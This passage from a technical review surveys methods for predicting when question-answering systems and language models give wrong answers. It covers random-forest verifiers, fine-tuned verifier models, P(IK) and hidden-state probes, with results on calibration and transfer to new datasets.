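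The verifier helped users with unfamiliar questions very little. Of the answers they were shown, 60% were right, compared with 58% under the maximum-probability score. The system met its 80% target only because about nine in ten of its answers to SQuAD questions were right. An operator who reports overall accuracy could easily miss that four in ten answers to unfamiliar questions are wrong.

### What the surface features contribute

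Kamath and colleagues tested which inputs mattered by removing them in turn. Removing all the probabilities lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 24.6%. Removing passage length lowered it to 51.7%, and removing answer length barely changed it.

They give two reasons why passage length is useful. A longer passage contains more spans that could be mistaken for the answer, which should hold in any dataset. Passage length also varies a great deal between datasets, so it helps indicate where a question came from and therefore how far to trust BERT's probabilities. The second use is riskier because it works on a new source only if passages of that length were about as difficult in the training data.

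Two other features, the length of the question and the number of words it shares with the passage, did not improve results on the validation data. Kamath and colleagues suspect that the effect of question length differs between datasets. In SQuAD, a longer question may give the system more words to match against the passage. In HotpotQA, it may contain a conjunction joining two requirements, which a system trained on SQuAD handles badly.

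The verifier needs to combine a rough estimate of the question's source with the system's confidence in the particular answer. Recognising the source is not enough on its own. Kamath and colleagues tested this with an outlier detector, training the same random forest, on the same inputs, to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and using its output as the confidence score. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.9%, ten points lower than with the maximum-probability score.

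The verifier beat the maximum-probability score in all 20 pairings, but by very different amounts. Training on TriviaQA helped most with SearchQA and vice versa. Training on NewsQA, the only other dataset that doesn't use Wikipedia, helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA. Kamath and colleagues, who had kept only its hard questions, attribute this to HotpotQA's focus on combining facts. A system trained on SQuAD can fail at this in ways that a verifier has little chance to learn from the other four datasets.

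### Mistakes that belonged to the grader

Kamath and colleagues found that some of their verifier's worst apparent errors were not real mistakes. They trained it on SQuAD and NewsQA, took the 1,000 answers marked wrong that it had scored highest, and read a sample of 100. With TriviaQA as the new domain, 62 of the 100 were valid alternative answers or differed from the reference only in where the span began or ended. With HotpotQA, the figure was 34.

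These percentages describe the most extreme cases, so they are not the grader's overall error rate. They do mean that the verifier's coverage figures are too low. The same bad labels probably affected the maximum-probability score, in which case the comparison between the two is more reliable than either figure alone.

The researchers also read right answers to which the verifier had given very low scores. Of the 100 from TriviaQA, 45 depended on connecting a name or pronoun to something much earlier in the passage, or to the article's title. Another 25 came from passages without enough evidence to answer the question, so a low score was reasonable. Of the 100 from HotpotQA, 65 were the only plausible span in the passage, so BERT could have found them by elimination, without combining any facts. Getting such a question right is weak evidence that the system could answer a similar one with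 two plausible candidates in the passage.

### Where the advantage disappears

Kamath and colleagues also varied the mixture from all SQuAD to all new questions. The verifier had its clearest advantage over the maximum-probability score when the test set contained both. At either extreme, the two methods' areas were nearly equal.

A little algebra explains most of this. Let p be the maximum-probability score and d the source of the question, and suppose the verifier has learned nothing more than a separate correction for each source,

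c = g(p, d),

where g rises with p for every d. On a test set from one source, d is the same for every question, so sorting the answers by c gives the same order as sorting them by p. Coverage at a given accuracy and the area under the curve cannot change, although calibration may improve a lot. On a mixture, c can move answers from one source above or below answers from the other. A verifier can improve the ranking within one source only if its inputs distinguish between answers with the same p.

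Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, retested the seven-input verifier on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and found the same pattern. They measured the area under a curve of average answer quality against coverage, where higher is better. When trained on 500 graded answers from the dataset it was tested on, the verifier scored 76.6 on TriviaQA, against 76.7 for the maximum-probability score, and 76.8 on HotpotQA, against 75.7. With 100 graded answers, it scored lower than the maximum-probability score on both. On test sets that mixed SQuAD with a source the verifier had not seen, it scored higher in all six pairings, by 0.6 to 2.7 points.

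The six pairings included an adversarial version of SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. This was the only unmixed test set where the seven inputs clearly helped, raising the score from 70.9 to 76.8 after training on adversarial examples. The improvement did not transfer to TriviaQA alone, where the same verifier scored 73.3, more than three points below the untrained score.

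Ye and Durrett got better results by adding inputs that describe how the primary system reached its answer. They masked words in the question and passage and used the change in the answer's probability to estimate how much each word had contributed. They then summed the contributions by part of speech. If the proper nouns in the question had contributed little, for instance, the answer was more likely to be wrong. The verifier scored 83.9 on the adversarial questions with these inputs, and it beat the maximum-probability score by 3.0 to 6.7 points on the six mixed pairings. The gains on unmixed TriviaQA and HotpotQA were smaller, at 2.0 and 2.5 points. The method also requires many extra runs of the primary system for each answer. These inputs did not make verifiers transfer to or from the adversarial set either.

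A second limit on the original result is that it assumes the developer has no examples from the source users will ask about. When Kamath and colleagues allowed such examples, retraining the primary system on them and using its maximum-probability score gave an area of 16.35, better than the 17.87 they got by training a verifier on them. Retraining has the advantage of improving the answers, which a verifier can only withhold. The benefit depends heavily on the source. Retraining on 2,000 examples from the source raised BERT's accuracy from 18% to 60% on SearchQA, but by only two points on TriviaQA. A developer who uses a commercial model and cannot retrain it may have to train a verifier instead.

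### Adding the question and the passage

Seven numbers contain almost no information about the content of a question. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, also gave the verifier a summary of the text. They ran the question and passage through the BERT question-answering model and averaged the 768-number vectors that its last layer produces for each token. A set of boosted decision trees, a method related to the random forest, took this average as input. In the fullest version, it also received 17 numbers based on the features of Kamath and colleagues, including dropout results, and a second average computed after machine-translating the passage into French or German and back.

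One verifier was trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA, and another on SQuAD and Natural Questions. Each was tested on held-out questions from the datasets it was trained on and on the four remaining datasets. The table gives AUROC.

| Inputs | SQuAD and HotpotQA | Four other datasets | SQuAD and Natural Questions | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score only | 0.580 | 0.565 | 0.715 | 0.667 |
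| 17 numerical features | 0.623 | 0.607 | 0.755 | 0.692 |
| Text average alone | 0.668 | 0.641 | 0.763 | 0.694 |
| Text average and 17 features | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.770 | 0.704 |
| The same, with back-translated passage | 0.703 | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.721 |

Every addition helped on new datasets as well as familiar ones. The text's contribution is less clear, because for the verifier trained with Natural Questions, the text average did no better on new datasets than the 17 features. The baseline in the first row may be weak, because Zhang and colleagues describe it as the sum of the system's raw scores for the start and end of the answer rather than a probability.

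They ran two further analyses that help explain the gains. When they plotted the text averages for SQuAD and HotpotQA, a straight line separated the two datasets almost perfectly, while right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. They also tested a verifier that had no access to the primary system's scores, internals or even its answer. It took a summary of the question and passage from a standard BERT model and learned from a few thousand graded examples. It still beat the maximum score on new datasets, with an AUROC of 0.626 against 0.565 in the first setting. Such a verifier can learn which kinds of question the system tends to get wrong, which is useful by itself when a test set has several sources.

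Text summaries can also help when a verifier is trained and tested on the same source, but that benefit transferred poorly. On adversarial SQuAD questions, the text average raised AUROC from 0.537 to 0.632 when the verifier had trained on other adversarial questions. After training on six ordinary datasets, the gain was only from 0.522 to 0.536, which is close to guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also used their verifier to choose between answers. For each question, a search-based system supplied up to 1,000 candidate spans, and the verifier picked one. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 41.4%, and the share of questions with the right answer among the top five candidates rose from 57.8% to 59.0%. Gains this small would be expected if the verifier mostly detects hard questions.

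### Systems that find their own passages

The systems described so far mostly received the right passage along with the question. A practical system has to search for it. A retriever scores documents from a large collection, and a reader takes an answer from the best ones. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, write the confidence of the whole system as

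P(answer | question) = Σ P(documents | question) · P(answer | question, documents),

where the sum runs over the possible sets of documents. Readers usually train only on passages that contain the answer, so they can be very confident when the retriever has found the wrong one. Asked how many episodes there had been of "Corrie", the nickname of a British soap opera, one system retrieved an article about a different series and answered "ten". Its confidence was 0.49. A verifier made of boosted trees, with raw scores from the retriever and the reader as inputs, lowered this to 0.06.

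For a system that extracts answers from retrieved text, a verifier that used only the reader's scores reduced calibration error from 0.371 to 0.047, and one trained on the retriever's and reader's scores together reduced it to 0.030. Calibrating the retriever first and then the reader gave an error of 0.127, which was worse than ignoring the retriever. A likely cause is that the retriever's training labels count any document containing the answer string as relevant, even if it is about something else.

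The boosted trees ranked answers better than temperature scaling on a system that writes its answers, reducing the area under the risk-coverage curve from 53.6 to 39.1, compared with 44.9 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling did slightly better on the extractive system. It could change the order of the answers here because the retriever and the reader each had its own temperature.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also trained verifiers on Natural Questions alone and tested them on mixtures with growing shares of TriviaQA. The area for the uncorrected system got much worse as the share rose, while the calibrated versions stayed fairly steady, and the boosted trees did best. This agrees with Kamath and colleagues' SQuAD-only result that a verifier can help on a mixture without having trained on one. On a set of unanswerable questions, every method improved on the uncorrected system, and the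 trees again did best. But on the system that writes its answers, the trees lowered confidence in right answers by 38%, nearly as much as in wrong ones (46%).

The trees' extra flexibility made their calibration worse as the number of inputs grew. Their calibration error rose from 0.030 to 0.051 when the extractive system read 50 documents instead of ten. The error for temperature scaling, which fits only two numbers, stayed at about 0.03.

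### A negative result and how it fits

By 2022 several papers had reported gains from small verifiers, but each had tested on its own tasks. In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) compared the methods on 17 datasets covering question answering, duplicate detection and natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The primary systems were all BERT-base. No method beat the maximum-probability score consistently and by a considerable margin, and Varshney et al. recommended testing future methods across tasks and settings.

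The two papers' question-answering results are similar, although their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Varshney and colleagues trained a random forest with the same seven inputs on held-out SQuAD answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 6.71 to 6.15 on SQuAD, and from 46.73 to 45.93 on average over the new datasets, which they tested one at a time. For a verifier trained only on SQuAD, Kamath and colleagues had reported a fall from 20.54 to 19.27 on mixtures of datasets. That 1.27-point improvement is larger but still modest, though it looks more impressive when expressed as a 5.4-point gain in coverage at 80% accuracy.

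Two features of the design kept the improvements small. Varshney and colleagues drew each test set from a single source, so a correction for each source could not change the ranking. They also did not add a second source to the verifier's training data, a step that had increased the reduction in area from 1.27 to 2.07 points in the earlier work.

Their detailed results are more favourable to the random forest than the headline result. They trained primary systems on six datasets across the three tasks. On new sources, the forest had a lower average risk area than the maximum-probability score for all six, by between 0.6 and 2.3 points. On adversarial test sets, it was worse for five of the six. This suggests that the forest helps slightly on ordinary new questions but tends to do slightly worse than the maximum-probability score on questions designed to mislead the primary system.

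In-distribution gains can shrink on data from other sources, as one case from natural language inference shows. On a set of dialogue sentences, the forest cut the area from 7.36 to 3.88 by using the predicted label as an input. The system was right 94% of the time when it predicted that one sentence followed from the other, 91% when it predicted a contradiction, and 76% when it predicted neither. On sentences from other sources, the forest cut the area only from 53.59 to 52.35.

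The two groups' results also conflict on verifiers that read text. Varshney and colleagues trained a full BERT model to predict correctness from the text, and it did worse on SQuAD than the maximum-probability score, with an area of 14.72, more than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues had found that a text summary alone beat the maximum score. Mixing datasets is again a plausible explanation, because text easily reveals which dataset a question belongs to, which helps only if the test set contains more than one. But the two verifiers were also built differently, and neither group ran an experiment to determine which difference explains the conflict.

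### The same design on larger models

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied this low-compute design to language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that write free text, in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*. Their random forest took as input the probabilities of the answer's tokens and the entropy at each token, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. They compared it with scores that need no training on TriviaQA, whose questions the models answered from memory, and on CoQA, whose questions are about a given text.

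When the forest was trained and tested on the same dataset, it had a higher AUROC than the best untrained score for all three models on both datasets, by 0.004 to 0.064. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it was ahead in three of the six cases, by up to 0.028, and behind in three, by 0.003 or less. The comparison somewhat favours the untrained scores, because the best one for each test was chosen after the results were known. No single untrained score was best on every dataset, so a developer without labels would not know which to use.

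Text-only verifiers still transfer poorly to new datasets. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) trained several on answers from Qwen3.5-9B, giving them the question, the answer and, where there was one, the passage. On familiar datasets, these verifiers came within a few points of a detector that uses the model's internal activations. With passages from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, neither of which was in the training data, the largest text verifier's AUROC dropped to the low 0.60s, below that of simple linear models based on word counts. The activation-based detector scored 0.90 and 0.93 on the same two datasets.

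## Language models fine-tuned as verifiers

A random forest can learn that long passages tend to go with wrong answers, but it can't use knowledge of the subject to recognize a false answer. A language model may be able to, if its training covered the subject. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, teaches the model to output a score for how likely an answer is to be correct.

### Choosing among a hundred solutions

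Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early verifier of this kind at OpenAI. They commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic to solve. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, for two passes through the 7,500 training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each of those problems and label each solution by whether its final number is right.
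3. Train a second model for one pass through the resulting 750,000 solutions to predict the labels.

For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. With a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each, this method did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The generator trains for only two passes over the training data because its solutions become too similar after that, which leaves fewer distinct solutions to choose from.

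The verifier outputs a score after every token of a solution and is trained to match each score to the finished solution's label. This is harder to learn than a single score at the end, but it eventually worked better. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that it encourages the model to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising final answers. They also attribute to memorised answers their finding that, with few training problems, using a verifier did no better than fine-tuning the generator alone.

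Two of their findings suggest the verifier may not follow the reasoning closely. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so the verifier may often rely on rough cues to tell which of a given generator's solutions are right. For the smaller models, sampling more solutions improved accuracy only up to about 400 per problem, after which accuracy fell, probably because a wider search turns up more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. All the tests used GSM8K, so they provide no evidence about transfer to new domains.

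### How a language model outputs a probability

At each token of a text, a language model computes a hidden state h, a vector of several thousand numbers. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of h with a stored vector u for each token in its vocabulary. The results are raw scores called logits, which the model converts to probabilities. A developer can use this computation in two ways to estimate whether an answer is correct.

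One is to add an output head, which consists of a new vector w and a constant b. The verifier's estimate, read off at the last token of the input, is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

The other is to ask the model about the answer, much as P(True) does, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no":

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_yes − u_no)·h)).

The second equality holds because each token's probability is proportional to exp(u·h). The yes/no question is therefore equivalent to an output head with w = u_yes − u_no and b = 0. In practice, though, a new head starts with arbitrary weights, and Kadavath and colleagues note that it is of little use before training. With the yes/no question, training starts from whatever ability the model already has to judge answers when asked. Cobbe and colleagues took an intermediate approach, reserving one token in the vocabulary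 and learning only how to scale and shift its logit.

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for an answer with label y (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) is

−y·ln p − (1 − y)·ln(1 − p).

A score of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. As with soft labels, the average loss is lowest when the score matches the share of correct answers, so training with this loss encourages calibrated scores on data like the training data. Squared error is minimized at the same score. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error by default and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

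Kadavath et al. updated every weight in the model. Kapoor et al. and Xiao et al. used low-rank adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to an original weight matrix W, so the layer uses W + s·BA, where s is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Calibration depends heavily on training details that have much less effect on ranking. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions of ordinary text close to the original model's. Averaged over six models, this cut the calibration error from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. Xiao and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of examples that contribute to each update of the weights. Of the eight verifiers they tried, the one trained with a batch size of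 1 was the most accurate, predicting 81.0% of labels correctly, but also the worst calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.146. A batch size of 16 gave an accuracy of 79.2% and a calibration error of 0.025, and a batch size of 128 gave 75.0% and 0.102.

### A verifier that sees only the question

Kadavath and colleagues ran the first detailed test of how far this kind of fine-tuning transfers. Their P(IK) verifier, a 52-billion-parameter model with an added head, is given the question but no answer. They trained one version on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing short Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K. The table gives AUROC.

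| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The trivia-trained verifier scored higher on arithmetic than on trivia. This probably reflects the nature of arithmetic more than successful transfer, since the size of the numbers often shows how hard a sum is. A fairer comparison is with a version trained on the task being tested. The trivia-trained verifier's margin above 0.5 was 88% of that version's margin on arithmetic, 49% on Python and 30% on LAMBADA.

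The GSM8K row is the most useful to someone who cannot predict what users will ask, because GSM8K was not in the training data. Adding three other tasks to that data raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752. But one of the three was arithmetic, which every GSM8K problem requires, so the improvement might be smaller for a task that has less in common with the training data.

Calibration transferred badly. On LAMBADA the trivia-trained verifier gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. On GSM8K it was mostly underconfident, but the version trained on four tasks was overconfident. A developer therefore cannot correct for a new task by always raising or always lowering all scores. Among models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the larger ones generally ranked unfamiliar questions better.

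The verifier also responded sensibly to information it had never seen in training, which is evidence that it had not just memorised which topics are hard. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, but rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. On GSM8K problems, the score generally rose as Kadavath and colleagues revealed more of a worked solution as a hint. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less than sound ones, and hints copied from a different problem lowered it.

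### Frozen features against adapters

Kapoor and colleagues gave the verifier both the question and the answer, and tested how much of the model needs to change. They compared three designs on LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. The first freezes the language model and trains a small network on its last layer. The second adds low-rank adapters to the model, and the third combines adapters with a yes/no question. The training answers came from 16 public datasets. The test questions came from MMLU, once with the answer choices and once without. When the choices were hidden, the primary system had to write its own answer.

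When the choices were shown, a verifier using frozen features beat the untrained scores. For written answers, good performance required adapters. The verifier with adapters and the yes/no question did better than the frozen-feature one in both formats, and the difference was largest when the answer format changed between training and testing. A frozen-feature verifier trained on multiple-choice answers did not transfer well to written ones. The one with adapters and the question did, and it even outperformed a frozen-feature verifier trained on written answers. Transfer from written answers to multiple choice was easier.

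Kapoor and colleagues tested whether their verifier transfers to new subjects by sorting its training questions into MMLU's broad categories. Almost none of the questions belonged to the social sciences, yet the verifier did about as well on social science questions as on the rest. They concluded that learned estimates generalise to new subjects and formats.

The conclusion is fair for the changes they tested, but most of those changes were small. The 16 training datasets include school science exams, common-sense questions, mathematical word problems and reading comprehension. MMLU also consists of exam questions, so a question about economics introduced a new topic but not a new kind of question. In the format tests, the questions came from the same source, and the main change was whether the primary system received the answer choices. No test on MMLU is comparable to the change from trivia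 to Python functions, which had halved the P(IK) verifier's advantage over guessing.

The coding test differed much more from the training data, which contained no programming. Its answers were programs instead of facts or short phrases, and its labels came from running the code. The table compares the trained verifier, which uses adapters and answers a yes/no question, with the original model answering the same kind of question.

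| Primary system | Problems solved, out of 62 | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

The LLaMA-2 ranking result depends on only two correct programs and can be ignored. For the two Mistral models, the trained verifier's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06 and 0.09, by a standard approximation, so the gains of 0.19 and 0.23 are probably real, though their size is uncertain. Calibration got slightly worse for two of the three systems, and even in the best case the scores were off by 21 percentage points on average. Ranking transferred to a very different task far better than calibration did, as it had for P(IK) on arithmetic.

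To investigate what the verifier had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong option but kept the original labels. A verifier trained on this data could learn only which questions the primary system tends to get right. It performed about as well as the frozen-feature design, but much worse than a verifier trained on the real answers. The normal verifier therefore gets a good part of its skill from recognising hard questions and the rest from checking the answer.

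### One model predicting another's errors

Experiments have found little sign of an advantage in building the verifier from the primary system itself, even though that system's weights might contain information about its own weak points that no other model has. In the version of their generalized correctness models paper presented at ICML 2026, Xiao and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, each trained to predict both its own results on MMLU and the other's. When they could see the answers, Qwen was better at predicting both models' results. It also answered more of the questions correctly, 83.5% against Llama's 78.3%.

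Xiao and colleagues then hid the answers so that Qwen's greater knowledge would no longer help it check them. Llama predicted its own successes and failures with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Always predicting success would also have been about 78% accurate, which weakens the comparison.

AUROC provides a better test, and Kadavath and colleagues reported it for their two models trained on different text, here called A and B. Verifiers built from A and from B predicted A's results on trivia equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. In predicting B's results, the verifier built from B scored 0.872 and the one built from A scored 0.846. Building the verifier from the model it judged therefore helped slightly in one case and not at all in the other. In one pair tested by Kapoor and colleagues, Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. These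 results suggest that the verifier's knowledge of the subject matters more than how closely it is related to the primary system. A developer who uses a commercial model with hidden weights can therefore build a verifier from any strong open model.

If errors can be predicted from outside a system, one verifier can also learn from several primary systems at once. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded MMLU answers of eight systems and included the system's name in each prompt. They compared this pooled verifier with verifiers trained on the answers of a single system. The pooled training data included no answers from two of the systems in the table, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B.

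| Primary system | In the pool? | AUROC, single-system verifier | AUROC, pooled verifier | ECE, single-system verifier | ECE, pooled verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Phi-3-mini | No | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

For each of the two unseen systems, the pooled verifier ranked answers at least as well as a verifier trained specifically for that system, and its probabilities were good without adjustment. This may be partly because the pooled verifier was trained on eight times as many graded answers as each single-system one. Including the system's name in the prompt helped only slightly. When the verifier was given only the letter of the chosen option, removing the name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the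 0.810 of a single-system verifier with the same input.

The pooled verifier also still worked when a system's settings changed. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B to four bits per weight changed whether it was right on 20% of the questions, but did not lower the verifier's AUROC. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode changed whether it was right on 15% and lowered AUROC from 0.872 to 0.827, while calibration stayed good. However, all these tests of new systems and settings used MMLU questions, so the subjects and style of question stayed the same.

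### From exam questions to trivia

Transfer to new questions proved harder than transfer to a new primary system. Xiao and colleagues trained the pooled verifier only on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA. Accuracy in this table is the share of labels predicted correctly.

| Confidence score on TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained yes/no question | 0.839 | 0.155 | 82.7% |
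| Single-system verifier trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 | 84.4% |
| Pooled verifier trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 | 82.8% |
| Pooled verifier, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 | 84.4% |

The pooled verifier ranked the trivia answers as well as one trained on trivia, but its calibration error was more than four times as large. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, removed most of the difference in calibration error. This step fitted a smooth curve from the verifier's score to the observed share of correct answers. It also raised accuracy, because a score of 0.5 now corresponded to an even chance of the answer being right. The ICML version repeats the 2025 figures.

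Grading 700 new answers takes a developer much less work than grading the 10,000 or so used to train the verifier on TriviaQA. But that verifier had an eighth as much training data as the pooled one, so the move from MMLU may have reduced performance even though the two had equal AUROC. The datasets are also fairly similar. Both mainly test factual knowledge, and a verifier that encodes the relevant fact can check the answer however the question is phrased. One calibration curve was enough because every test question came from the same new source.

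The ICML version adds Spider, a task in which the primary system translates a question into a database query. The pooled approach again ranked answers better than single-system verifiers. Its AUROC was 0.891 against their 0.838 for Qwen2.5-7B's queries, and 0.929 against 0.901 for Llama 3.1 8B's. Pooling therefore seems useful beyond factual questions.

### Prompting a model instead of training one

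An operator can skip fine-tuning and use a capable general model as a verifier by asking it whether an answer is right, without showing it a reference answer. Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B briefly discuss each MMLU answer and then state the probability that it was correct. They also tried adding the five most similar graded answers from the training data to the prompt.

| Verifier | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B's answers | AUROC, Gemma 3 27B's answers | ECE for the two systems |
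|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.833 | 0.725 | 0.161 and 0.166 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted with five graded answers | 0.862 | 0.796 | 0.103 and 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B, pooled fine-tuning | 0.890 | 0.865 | 0.023 and 0.029 |

Including graded examples in the prompt helped Qwen3-32B but not Qwen3-8B. With the examples, Qwen3-32B predicted almost as many labels correctly as the fine-tuned model, but it was worse at ranking and calibration, which matter more for selective answering. It also took about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with an eighth of a second for the fine-tuned model. Prompting with graded examples is therefore a reasonable fallback for an operator who cannot train a model, though it still requires labels.

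Asking a model a yes/no question about whether its answer was correct, without training it for the task, worked especially badly for Llama 3 70B, which had an AUROC of 0.584 on its own MMLU answers. The pooled verifier, with about a ninth as many parameters, reached 0.849 on the same answers. With an acceptable error rate of 5%, the system could answer 30 percentage points more of the questions using the pooled verifier than using Llama's own confidence.

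All these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and it is uncertain whether better models close the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved with size, and that larger models gained more accuracy from keeping only the answers they rated above one half. But Kapoor and colleagues found that, across the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models, prompted scores ranked answers only slightly better as the models became more accurate, and their calibration did not improve. Even the best prompted model did much worse than a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B. Different prompts and tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Kadavath and colleagues gave their models up to twenty worked examples, while Kapoor and colleagues gave none.

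Verifying answers may also get harder as the question-answering system improves. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

### Answers from newer systems

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trained verifier keeps working as the question-answering systems it checks improve. The judges read a question and two answers from the same system, one right and one wrong, and pick the better one without seeing a reference answer. Knowing which questions are hard doesn't help a judge choose between the two answers, so the test isolates the ability to check an answer.

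Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three models as judges, using three training methods for each. Their main questions were competition-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. The older primary systems, which included Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, solved 17% to 26% of them, and the newer ones, which included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges trained on the older systems' answers were less accurate on the newer systems' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

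Results for the judges trained on newer answers suggest that those answers were not simply harder to judge. Eight of these nine judges did better on the newer answers than on the older ones. They also beat the older judges on the newer answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and trailed them by at most 3.3 points on the older answers. The age of the training data therefore at least partly explains why the older judges did worse on newer answers, and a judge retrained on current answers can usually replace the old one without much loss. For two of the three models, continuing to train the old judge on newer answers worked nearly as well as starting afresh.

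These findings are less favourable than the pooled verifier's results on unseen systems, but the two experiments differ. The pool included systems with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so a new system was unlikely to fall far outside that range. The pooled verifier also scored answers to different questions, mostly factual ones, so recognising hard questions could improve its results. A developer choosing among solutions to difficult mathematics problems should expect results closer to those of Singh and colleagues.

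They also tested each judge on fresh answers to questions from its training data and on answers to unseen questions from the same source. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points, and the largest judge usually lost the most. The judges evidently learn something specific to their training questions, most likely the answers. A team that tests a verifier on new answers to old questions will therefore overestimate how well it works on new questions, even when the subject and format stay the same.

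## Probes that read a model's hidden states

A probe is a classifier that predicts errors from the hidden states a language model already computes. Training one leaves the model unchanged, unlike fine-tuning the model to judge answers. Kapoor and colleagues compared adapters with a probe on the last layer, which used the model's frozen features. Probes take little compute to train and add almost none to each answer, but the developer needs access to the model's internals, which sellers of commercial models rarely give.

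### Building a probe

The developer collects graded answers, as for any other verifier, but also saves the hidden state h that the primary system computed at one layer and one token of each answer. A small classifier then learns to predict the grade from h. The developer usually tries several layers and keeps the one whose classifier does best on held-out questions, because the best layer isn't known in advance. The best layer tends to be between the middle and the end of the model.

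The usual classifier is logistic regression, which turns h into a score p in the same way as an output head, with a vector w and a constant b. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty,

L = −Σ yᵢ·ln pᵢ − Σ (1 − yᵢ)·ln(1 − pᵢ) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²,

where the sums run over the graded answers. The first term grows when correct answers get low scores, and the second grows when wrong answers get high ones. The third term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

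The penalty matters because a hidden state contains so many numbers. With 1,800 graded answers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, some w will almost always separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reported this problem even with 15,090 training examples. Under a default penalty, its probes fitted the training data almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.786 to 0.851 on test data. Tuning the penalty on the training data raised the test AUROC to 0.886 to 0.900. Reducing each hidden state to the 512 directions in which the training data varied most worked nearly as well.

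A probe is also sensitive to how the model runs. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained some probes at one numerical precision and tested them at another, and the probes' AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Anyone who compresses a model to save memory should therefore retest its probes.

### Which token to read

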